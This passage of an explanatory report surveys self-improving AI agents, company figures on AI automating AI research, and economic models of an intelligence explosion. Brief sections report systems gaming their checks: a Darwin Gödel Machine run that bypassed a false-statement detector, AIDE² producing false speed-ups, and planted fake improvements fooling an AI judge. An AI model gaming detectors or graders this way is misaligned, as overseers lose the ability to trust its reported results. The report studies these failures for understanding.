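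One edit in the ancestry of the best version added code that checks whether each finished attempt left the software unchanged or changed only its test files, since neither can repair a fault. If so, the code restores the software to its original state and restarts the agent with a note about what went wrong, allowing three attempts in all. Later edits let the agent view selected lines of a file and replace one exact passage without overwriting the rest.

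After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 per cent. It roughly matched a leading open-source agent that people had built around the same model, which solved 51 per cent of the same 200 tasks, but it still trailed the best commercial agents. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with parts of the process removed. When the original agent made all the edits, so that no improvement could help with the next one, the best score was 39 per cent. So 19 of the 30 points gained did not depend on recursion. The other 11 suggest that a better coding agent was also better at editing itself, although Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for Polyglot, a cheaper benchmark. Always choosing the highest scorer as the parent gave 39.7 per cent, and keeping only the latest working version gave 23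 per cent. Two ancestors of the winner had scored worse than their own parents, so a stricter rule for keeping changes would have discarded the lineage that produced the best result.

### Where the coding gains carried over

The best scaffolds also worked with other models and on other programming tasks, but some gains were tiny. Polyglot covers six programming languages. Each score in this table is the percentage of tasks solved.

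| Scaffold developed on | Tested on | Model used in the test | Original scaffold | Improved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
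| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

The SWE-bench scaffold clearly acquired some general ability to repair software. The Polyglot scaffold, which the program had developed with o3-mini, gained barely a point with either Claude model, so it may mostly have made up for o3-mini's weaknesses. In another test, a scaffold developed only on Python tasks also did well on tasks in other languages.

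All of this is programming, and the design relies on that. Editing a scaffold is itself a programming task, so the benchmark measures the same skill that the agent needs to produce the next version. This would not be true of a poetry benchmark, since an agent that wrote better poems would not necessarily write better code.

### AlphaEvolve and its own training

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves a program that the user supplies, not its own scaffold. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve* that the user marks the parts of the program that may change and writes a function that scores any version. Two Gemini models then read earlier versions and their scores and propose edits. The faster model supplies many ideas, and the stronger one supplies fewer but better ones. The best programs go into a database that later proposals draw on.

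AlphaEvolve can work on any problem whose solutions a computer can score, but not on problems where someone has to carry out each experiment by hand. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The textbook method takes 64, and the previous record of 49 came from a method Volker Strassen published in 1969. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75 per cent of the time and beat it about 20 per cent of the time.

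Google also applied it to the computer systems that Gemini runs on. Google Cloud reports that it sped up an important routine in Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. A better way of scheduling jobs freed an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and works better with stronger models, so using it to speed up Gemini's training creates a real but weak feedback loop. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1 per cent, and faster training produces a better model only if Google uses the saved computing power to train one. AlphaEvolve can work on a wide range of problems, but each run improves only one program, and a new way of multiplying grids of numbers doesn't help with the next geometry problem.

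### Agents that also rewrite the improver

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, point out that an agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at producing further improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine relied on a diagnosis step that people had designed for programming and that the agent couldn't edit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later made that step editable too, in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does tasks and another that edits both parts, but the underlying model still doesn't change.

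Hyperagents were developed on two unrelated tasks at once. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write a reward function, the scoring rule for reinforcement learning, to train a simulated four-legged robot. The scores below are medians of five runs on tasks held out for the final test.

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
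| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by people to each task | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The rise from zero on paper decisions exaggerates the improvement, because the starting agent scored zero only for failing to answer in the required format. The hyperagents' lead over the adapted version could be due to chance, but they reached that level without anyone adapting them by hand. On the robot task, they had practised writing rewards only for walking forward, and the test asked for rewards that would raise the robot's body as high as possible. They nearly always wrote rewards that made it jump, while the adapted version's rewards often only made it stand tall.

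Zhang and colleagues then moved the hyperagents to a third task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. At first they scored zero. With the editing part held fixed, 50 rounds of edits to the task part raised the score to 0.63, while an inexperienced editing part made no progress. Transferring only the experienced editing part gave 0.62, and transferring only the task part gave 0.10. The editing part had added code to track scores across versions and notes on why some versions had done better, both of which are useful for improving almost any agent.

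This is good evidence that skill at making improvements can carry over to another field, though the skill mostly saved time. After 200 rounds in which hyperagents could edit every part of themselves, the experienced ones reached 0.64 and the inexperienced ones 0.61, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement. In the main experiments, people still chose the tasks, the scoring and the rule for picking parents.

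Other successors have changed the search or used stronger models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive all of a version's descendants are, and Live-SWE-Agent, which adds to its own tools while working on a task. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) reports that a system called ELITE raised its score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent by changing only its scaffold. AIDE², from the start-up Weco, spent eight days unattended rewriting another agent that runs machine-learning experiments. It kept seven successive versions and made gains on unfamiliar tasks, but Huxiu's earlier survey found no evidence that the last version was better at improving agents than the first.

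A model can edit its own weights without the usual training. Liu (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to its graded answers. The model worked out where it was going wrong, changed some of the weights, tested the changes on practice problems and submitted only the edits that helped. One edit raised its accuracy on unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points, and accuracy kept rising over eight sessions. Smaller models from one family either made no edits or damaged themselves. An edit to the weights can affect everything a model does, so a gain on one kind of problem could come with losses elsewhere that the practice problems would not reveal.

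Wen (2026) reviews this kind of work in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making new ones. No study has yet shown that such improvement reliably accelerates.

### How the test limits the improvement

The systems differ greatly in design, but their gains follow their tests quite closely.

| System | What decided which changes to keep or build on | Where gains appeared |
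|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Results of one board game | That game |
| AlphaEvolve | A scoring function for one problem | That problem |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Hidden tests of repaired or newly written code | Other programming tasks, languages and models |
| Hyperagents | Scores on two unrelated tasks | Those tasks, and the ability to improve agents for a third |

A system that improves on a test can also improve at other tasks that use the same skills. Careful file editing helps fix bugs in any programming language, and good record-keeping helps improve any agent. How far these gains spread depends more on the range of skills the tests require than on the number of tests. Predicting the next piece of text is a single test, but doing it well draws on nearly everything people write about. Chess also takes great skill to win, though little of that skill is useful elsewhere.

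Automatic tests are easiest to write for games, programming and mathematics, so most self-improving systems work in those fields. A language model can grade almost anything, so using one as the judge would allow self-improvement in more fields. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Tang (2026) had a model organise copies of itself into teams, judge the teams' work and train on the results. After two cycles, its performance per unit of output text was 1.2 to 1.6 times higher on four benchmarks of open-ended tasks. Shorter answers would also raise that figure, so the quality of the answers may have improved by less.

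AI judges can also be easy to fool. In *Local-First RSI*, Kong (2026) planted 11 fake improvements in a small self-improvement loop, each designed to trick the grader. An AI judge accepted eight of them and never picked the genuine improvement. A fixed automatic check rejected all 11 and found the genuine one every time. The judge was a fairly small model that ran on a laptop, and a leading model might well do better.

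Automatic checks have loopholes too. In an experiment that used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce an agent's false statements, the program bypassed the detector, according to the blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*. AIDE² also produced false speed-ups. Keeping some tests hidden catches many such cases, but thorough checking is expensive. Huxiu cites an analysis in which it accounted for 75 to 94 per cent of the total cost.

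### Research without an automatic test

No program can score whether a research question is worth asking or whether an experiment settles it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on this kind of work, using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect that the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles its training data. Because neither paper was public, the agents could not look up the answers.

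Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate computing credit, and full web access. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers on the conference's scale, from 1 for a strong reject to 6 for a strong accept. One paper got a 2 and the other a 1.

The agents handled the engineering well, reviewing the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for logistics, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 study collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

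The agents' research judgement was much worse, and one human grader called the choice of experiments "bizarre". They began with ideas close to those of the human authors, then dropped them after weak experiments on small or artificial datasets. The personas agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent, although their own reviews still rated the papers as rejects. When a review criticised the basic design, they usually added caveats and carried on.

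Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Stronger models have since come out, but a repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same failures, and Hong's November tests found similar weaknesses in newer models. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research and how much is improving measurable scores, which agents already do well.

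A reliable AI reviewer could supply the missing test, which developers could then use to train agents to do better research through reinforcement learning. The agents' own reviewer looked promising because it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. It also accepted no drafts in 15 rounds of revision, but the experts rejected both papers, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

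## How much AI research AI now does

Leading AI companies do both open-ended research and research that a computer can score. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of this work AI now does. The companies collect most of these figures themselves, about their own products, and each figure covers only some of what their researchers do.

### Anthropic's figures for code and research

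*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's share of the code Anthropic approves rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Its 22 authors include Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. An Anthropic securities filing put Claude's share of code contributions at over 90 per cent for September 2026. These figures cover only who wrote the code and leave out the time people spend deciding what to build, instructing Claude and reviewing the result.

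Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, by Favaro and Clark, also reports that the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. The securities filing put the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times the 2024 level. Even if the two figures average over engineers differently, it is hard to believe that the company's engineers became several times more productive in three months.

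A more ambitious measure is the share of research and development that Claude carries out with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's estimates of this share as 1 per cent in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August. Anthropic's own models do the rating, which is a weakness because Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. The estimates still show that Claude's share of the code can be much larger than its share of the research. Claude led about 1 per cent of the research in March and was writing more than 80 per cent of the code by May.

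The remaining three-quarters of the work presumably includes much of the hardest judgement. Chan and colleagues cite Favaro and Clark's essay as evidence that AI can sometimes predict better than human experts which next steps in a project are worth taking. This evidence seems to conflict with the poor research judgement Kirgis and colleagues saw, but an agent could choose single steps well and still manage a six-day project badly.

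### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) examines whether coding agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. An AI classifier judges the outcomes, and the post groups the results by how long a person would need for each task. OpenAI sensibly leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, but this probably removes much open-ended research, where nobody can say by the end of the day whether the idea was right. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

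OpenAI published a follow-up in November, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, with estimates of how often agents succeed with no human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

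OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise since March does not reliably measure ability. At success rates of 79 per cent on monitoring tasks and 25 per cent on serving tasks, an equal number of each would give an overall rate of 52 per cent. If researchers then learned to assign three monitoring tasks for every serving task, the overall rate would rise to about 66 per cent without any improvement in the agents. Researchers who trust an agent more may also give it harder work, which would lower the success rate.

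In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But a month later, agents working on their own still failed about two-thirds of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Other OpenAI figures measure how much the company uses its agents. In mid-August, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. This figure counts the time agents run, whether or not they produce anything useful. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, up 62 per cent in a month, and EconoTimes reports that some of the increase may come from a move to more expensive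 models.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of research activity, using Epoch AI's classification, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the output. That is weak evidence about who does the planning, because a decision to drop a project can take one sentence, while the project's code can take thousands of lines. But OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The most concrete sign of change may be the decline of the office hours that several teams held to help colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them.

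### Code, speed and progress

None of these figures directly measures research progress. The share of code that AI writes, the speed-up researchers feel and the rate at which models improve are separate quantities, and one can rise a lot while another barely changes.

If a researcher spends 40 per cent of the week writing code and AI makes that part ten times faster, the same work takes 64 per cent of a week. The researcher is then about 1.6 times as fast, even though AI may be writing nearly all the code. If the researcher spends the saved time on experiments from which nobody learns anything, the models improve no faster than before.

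People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but the tasks had taken 19 per cent longer with AI. The tools in that trial are long obsolete, so the slowdown doesn't describe current tools, but the gap between the developers' estimates and the measured times is still a reason to treat self-reports with care. METR raised the same problem in May 2026, when it reviewed a February risk report from Anthropic that relied partly on a staff survey. It judged that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, its framing and its coarse questions, and because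 calibrated answers are known to be hard to get.

Estimates also vary widely with the question asked. Anthropic staff have informally estimated that internal models make them about 12 times faster. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents, and EconoTimes reports that the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or 40 per cent of its headcount. Taken literally, the headcount answer means that a team of 60 with agents would be about as good as a team of 100 without them, so agents make each person's work worth about 1.7 times as much. The two groups work at different companies, and OpenAI's question was hypothetical, but nothing obvious explains a gap as large as that between 1.7 and 12.

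In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask companies to publish more direct measures, such as the share of technical advances that AI produces and the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the company. They also estimate from engineers' reported speed-ups that the feedback loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

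The best outside evidence on progress itself comes from METR. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

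METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

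METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, this means that Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate, and would be progressing at about 1.2 times that old rate without AI. Readers cannot check this guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

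Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. Its August risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below twofold and called a higher figure than two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

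The index scores also fit a less dramatic explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that it matched a one-off jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Making a model larger is an ordinary way to raise capability and doesn't require AI to do the research. METR had argued against a jump alone, but its argument doesn't rule out a jump combined with a smaller acceleration. There is also a recent precedent for a speed-up with other causes. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in its index and noted that it roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

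Even a doubling of the pace of AI progress would imply that researchers had become much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. If each normally supplies half of it and compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If algorithms normally supply two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

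Better algorithms require computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour, and tripling that rate takes nine times as much labour. Her range is four to nine times. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster. Anthropic staff report a similar figure of 12.

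The agreement is interesting, but the result of the calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, tripling the rate of improvement would take only about five times as much labour. Cotra says a figure substantially above or below ten is plausible.

### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, provides a different kind of evidence. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next piece a probability of p, its loss on that piece is −ln p, and the overall loss is the average over all the pieces. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of 50 per cent has a loss of 0.69, which falls to 0.51 if the probability is 60 per cent. Researchers often report perplexity, which is e raised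 to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. The perplexities in these two examples are 2 and 1.67.

In November, OpenAI released its own record, which covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of code from OpenAI's software. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that perplexity is the measure to track because most techniques used to build AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor.

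In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This speedup is more surprising than one in a benchmark score would be, because each further reduction in loss usually takes a larger multiple of computing power than the last.

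The break could have come from AI-driven research or from a backlog at OpenAI. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong points out that OpenAI is widely understood to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Spud, the model that ended this gap, came out around March 2026, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then have scaled up several times in quick succession with computing power it already had. On this account, people did ordinary research at an ordinary pace and the results arrived together. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat, which seems right. If it is correct, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has worked through the backlog.

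Another limitation is that the test set contains only OpenAI's code. If the company put more or better code into its training data, loss would fall faster on it than on other kinds of text. A line fitted to a few months of models can also change a good deal when the next model is added.

Loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki and listed this as a caveat, because models learn to solve science problems and write code during reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those scores are on Epoch's scale, the difference equals about a year and a half of progress at the recent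 rate.

When OpenAI's loss broke from its trend, the Epoch Capabilities Index did not, and neither did the MCI, an index used by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In early December, METR hypothesized that this happened because models differ in how much they gain from producing more text before they answer, which loss does not reflect. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes the hypothesis. For now, the sharpest acceleration on record is in loss, which has diverged from what the finished models can do.

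### What 25 researchers expected

Field and colleagues finished their interviews just before the period when, according to METR, Anthropic sped up. Of the 25 participants, seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, including five PhD students, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate research, how companies would respond and what the risks were. Field grouped the answers into themes, and Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts.

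The researchers largely agreed about the early stages, in which AI would first make people faster and then handle parts of a project while people kept the overall direction. The published figures suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI have reached this second stage. Four participants measured progress by the length of the tasks AI could complete. They put it at one or two hours in 2025 and expected it to pass 40 hours. OpenAI's agents now complete about a third of the company's four-to-eight-hour tasks alone.

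The 25 researchers disagreed about what would happen once AI could run whole research projects. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers, but this difference is hard to interpret because the company researchers had seen more of the internal tools and also had more reason to believe in them. They disagreed less about the danger, with 20 of the 25 naming the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

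They also disagreed about whether companies would release models that could greatly speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, ten expected companies to keep such models for internal use, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as government action or the company's culture. Those who expected internal use mostly cited competition and the limited supply of computing power, which a company could use for its own research instead of serving customers. Those who expected a release cited the need for revenue. One participant from a non-profit called internal-only use a big risk factor "because there's just less information".

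## The conditions under which the feedback loop speeds up

Once AI could run whole research projects, better AI would speed up progress by adding to the research effort, but progress would also slow as the easy discoveries ran out. Whether progress would explode depends on which effect is stronger, and economists have a standard equation for comparing them.

### The Jones equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to explain how research makes whole economies more productive. Applied to AI, it describes the growth of algorithmic efficiency, written A. If developers need only a third as much training compute as before to reach the same capability, A has tripled. Cunningham and colleagues put the rise in A between 2019 and 2026 at about 700-fold, judging by the training needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, an early language model. The equation is:

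rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is.

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in the same time. If it is 0.6, they make only about 1.5 times as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work or spend their time coordinating.

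The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas becoming harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves A by the same percentage every year. If it is 0.5, the team's percentage gain halves each time A quadruples.

When β is above 0, a fixed number of researchers makes smaller and smaller percentage gains. Jones attributed steady economic growth to growth in the population, and with it the number of researchers. The leading AI companies fit this pattern, since their staff has grown two- to threefold a year. Their record therefore doesn't show how fast AI would improve if the research effort stopped growing.

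### Putting AI in the researchers' place

Suppose AI takes over all of the research. The amount of AI labour is then the computing power available for it, C, multiplied by how efficiently the AI uses that power, so L = C × A. If C stays fixed, it can become part of the constant, and the equation turns into:

rate of improvement in A = constant × A^(1 + λ − β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

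growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, A's percentage growth rate increases as A rises. If λ is smaller, A keeps rising but by a shrinking percentage. If the two are equal, A grows by a constant percentage.

The ratio λ/β measures the returns to research effort, meaning the percentage rise in A produced by a one per cent rise in cumulative research effort. Chan and colleagues call this ratio r, but Ord uses r for the combined exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both quantities pass 1 where λ equals β, but they generally differ elsewhere.

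The exponents in this table are only illustrations. The last column assumes that A takes 4.5 months to double the first time.

| λ | β | λ/β | 1 + λ − β | What happens to the growth rate | Time this takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Halves after A has risen about 1,000-fold | 63 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | Doubles after A has risen about 1,000-fold | 34 months |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 1.9 | 1.28 | Doubles after A has risen about 12-fold | 13 months |

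Progress in the top row slows, but so gradually that A still rises 1,000-fold in a little over five years. Someone living through it might not notice for a long time that the loop was too weak to sustain itself. Progress in the middle row accelerates, but for the first year it would look much the same as in the top row.

The returns to research effort determine whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between the exponents λ and β, which is harder to estimate than their ratio. With λ at 1.2 and β at 1, the returns are 1.2, as in the middle row, but the growth rate doubles after A has risen only 32-fold.

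### Estimates from past research

Eth and Davidson applied this kind of test to AI in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought. Cunningham and colleagues cite that report and earlier work as finding that better algorithms have not made further improvements easy enough to sustain progress without extra effort. This means β in the Jones equation has been above 0, so any lasting acceleration would have to come from AI adding to the research effort.

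*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates the returns in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort, and compared its growth with existing estimates of how fast algorithms had become more efficient. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. Chan and colleagues give very wide 90 per cent intervals for these estimates. The interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, while those for the other two fields include values both below and above 1 (0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71).

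Ho and Whitfill got a less explosive result with a different method, using data from OpenAI, where computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. If computing power counts for two-thirds of research effort, that effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, while algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled. The returns to research effort are then about 0.96, just too low for acceleration.

These figures assume that AI labour can substitute for all other inputs to research, including computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with two versions of one model and got opposite answers. Under a common middle assumption, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates all fall by two-thirds, to below 1.

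### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues used the paper-based estimates to work out how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation:

1. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so the difference is 0.39.
2. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before.
3. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double about 8.5 times, which is a rise of roughly 370-fold.
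4. Training efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, the second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and so on, and the growth rate has risen tenfold after about 17 months.

At that point, five weeks would bring as much progress as a year does today, provided the returns stay this high and nothing else slows progress.

It also relies on a λ of 1.40, which is hard to believe. That value means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, although crowding should keep λ at or below 1. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. They say the data are too thin to estimate λ and β separately, but hope that the ratio is still about right. Even if it is, the 17 months depend on the difference between λ and β. With the same ratio, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and about 44 months if λ is 0.5.

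The assumed starting pace could instead be too low. Chan and colleagues begin from today's rate of progress, but they also estimate that one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers once AI reached expert level. If so, switching to AI labour might sharply increase the rate of progress before any compounding began.

### Why the data are weak

Nobody knows which researchers to count when estimating the returns to research effort. Many language models use "residual connections", which let information skip layers of a network and owe a great deal to work in computer vision. A count of language papers misses that work, but adding every vision paper would include many that have nothing to do with language. Counting only a company's own staff leaves out the academic research it borrows from. Ho and Whitfill suspect that this makes the returns look too low,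 because academic research has probably grown more slowly than company research. Including it would lower the estimated growth in effort, and so raise the estimate of what each unit of effort achieved.

The data on progress are no better, with only one average growth rate of algorithmic efficiency for each field instead of a year-by-year record. The estimates therefore assume that progress was constant, but reasoning models may already have changed the rate.

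Computing power and algorithms also improved together throughout the period. Chan and colleagues point out that some of what looks like better software may have worked only because training runs were getting bigger. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. If so, the true returns with computing power held fixed would be lower than the estimates. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make the true returns higher than estimated.

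The equation itself is also a problem, because economists have tested it on economies in which the research workforce and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an AI workforce might grow by several orders of magnitude in a few years. The equation implies that a big enough workforce can produce any amount of progress in five minutes, but real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which the current state of the software limits how much progress extra researchers can add, but its parameters are even harder to estimate.

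The evidence is probably good enough to say that returns could be either well above 1 or below it. This leaves open whether the loop would speed up, because that depends on which side of 1 the returns fall.

### The strength of the loop in 2026

All of these estimates concern a future in which AI does the research alone. Cunningham and colleagues instead tested whether the present loop, with people still in it, is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, which means AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index as their measure of capability. The calculation has three steps:

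1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, counting both staff and computing power. The returns to research effort are therefore about 1.
2. Across past models, tripling the training compute goes with a rise of about 7 points on the index. Cunningham and colleagues assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, because either change allows three times as much effective training.
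3. With returns of 1, research effort has to triple for efficiency to go on tripling each year. If nothing else is growing, the extra 7 points of AI capability must triple the research effort by themselves. That works out at about 15 per cent for each point, continuously compounded.

For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

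The observed figure is lower, at about 9 per cent a point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, together with the coding agent Claude Code, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. The figure comes from spreading that fourfold gain over the 16 points (ln 4 ÷ 16).

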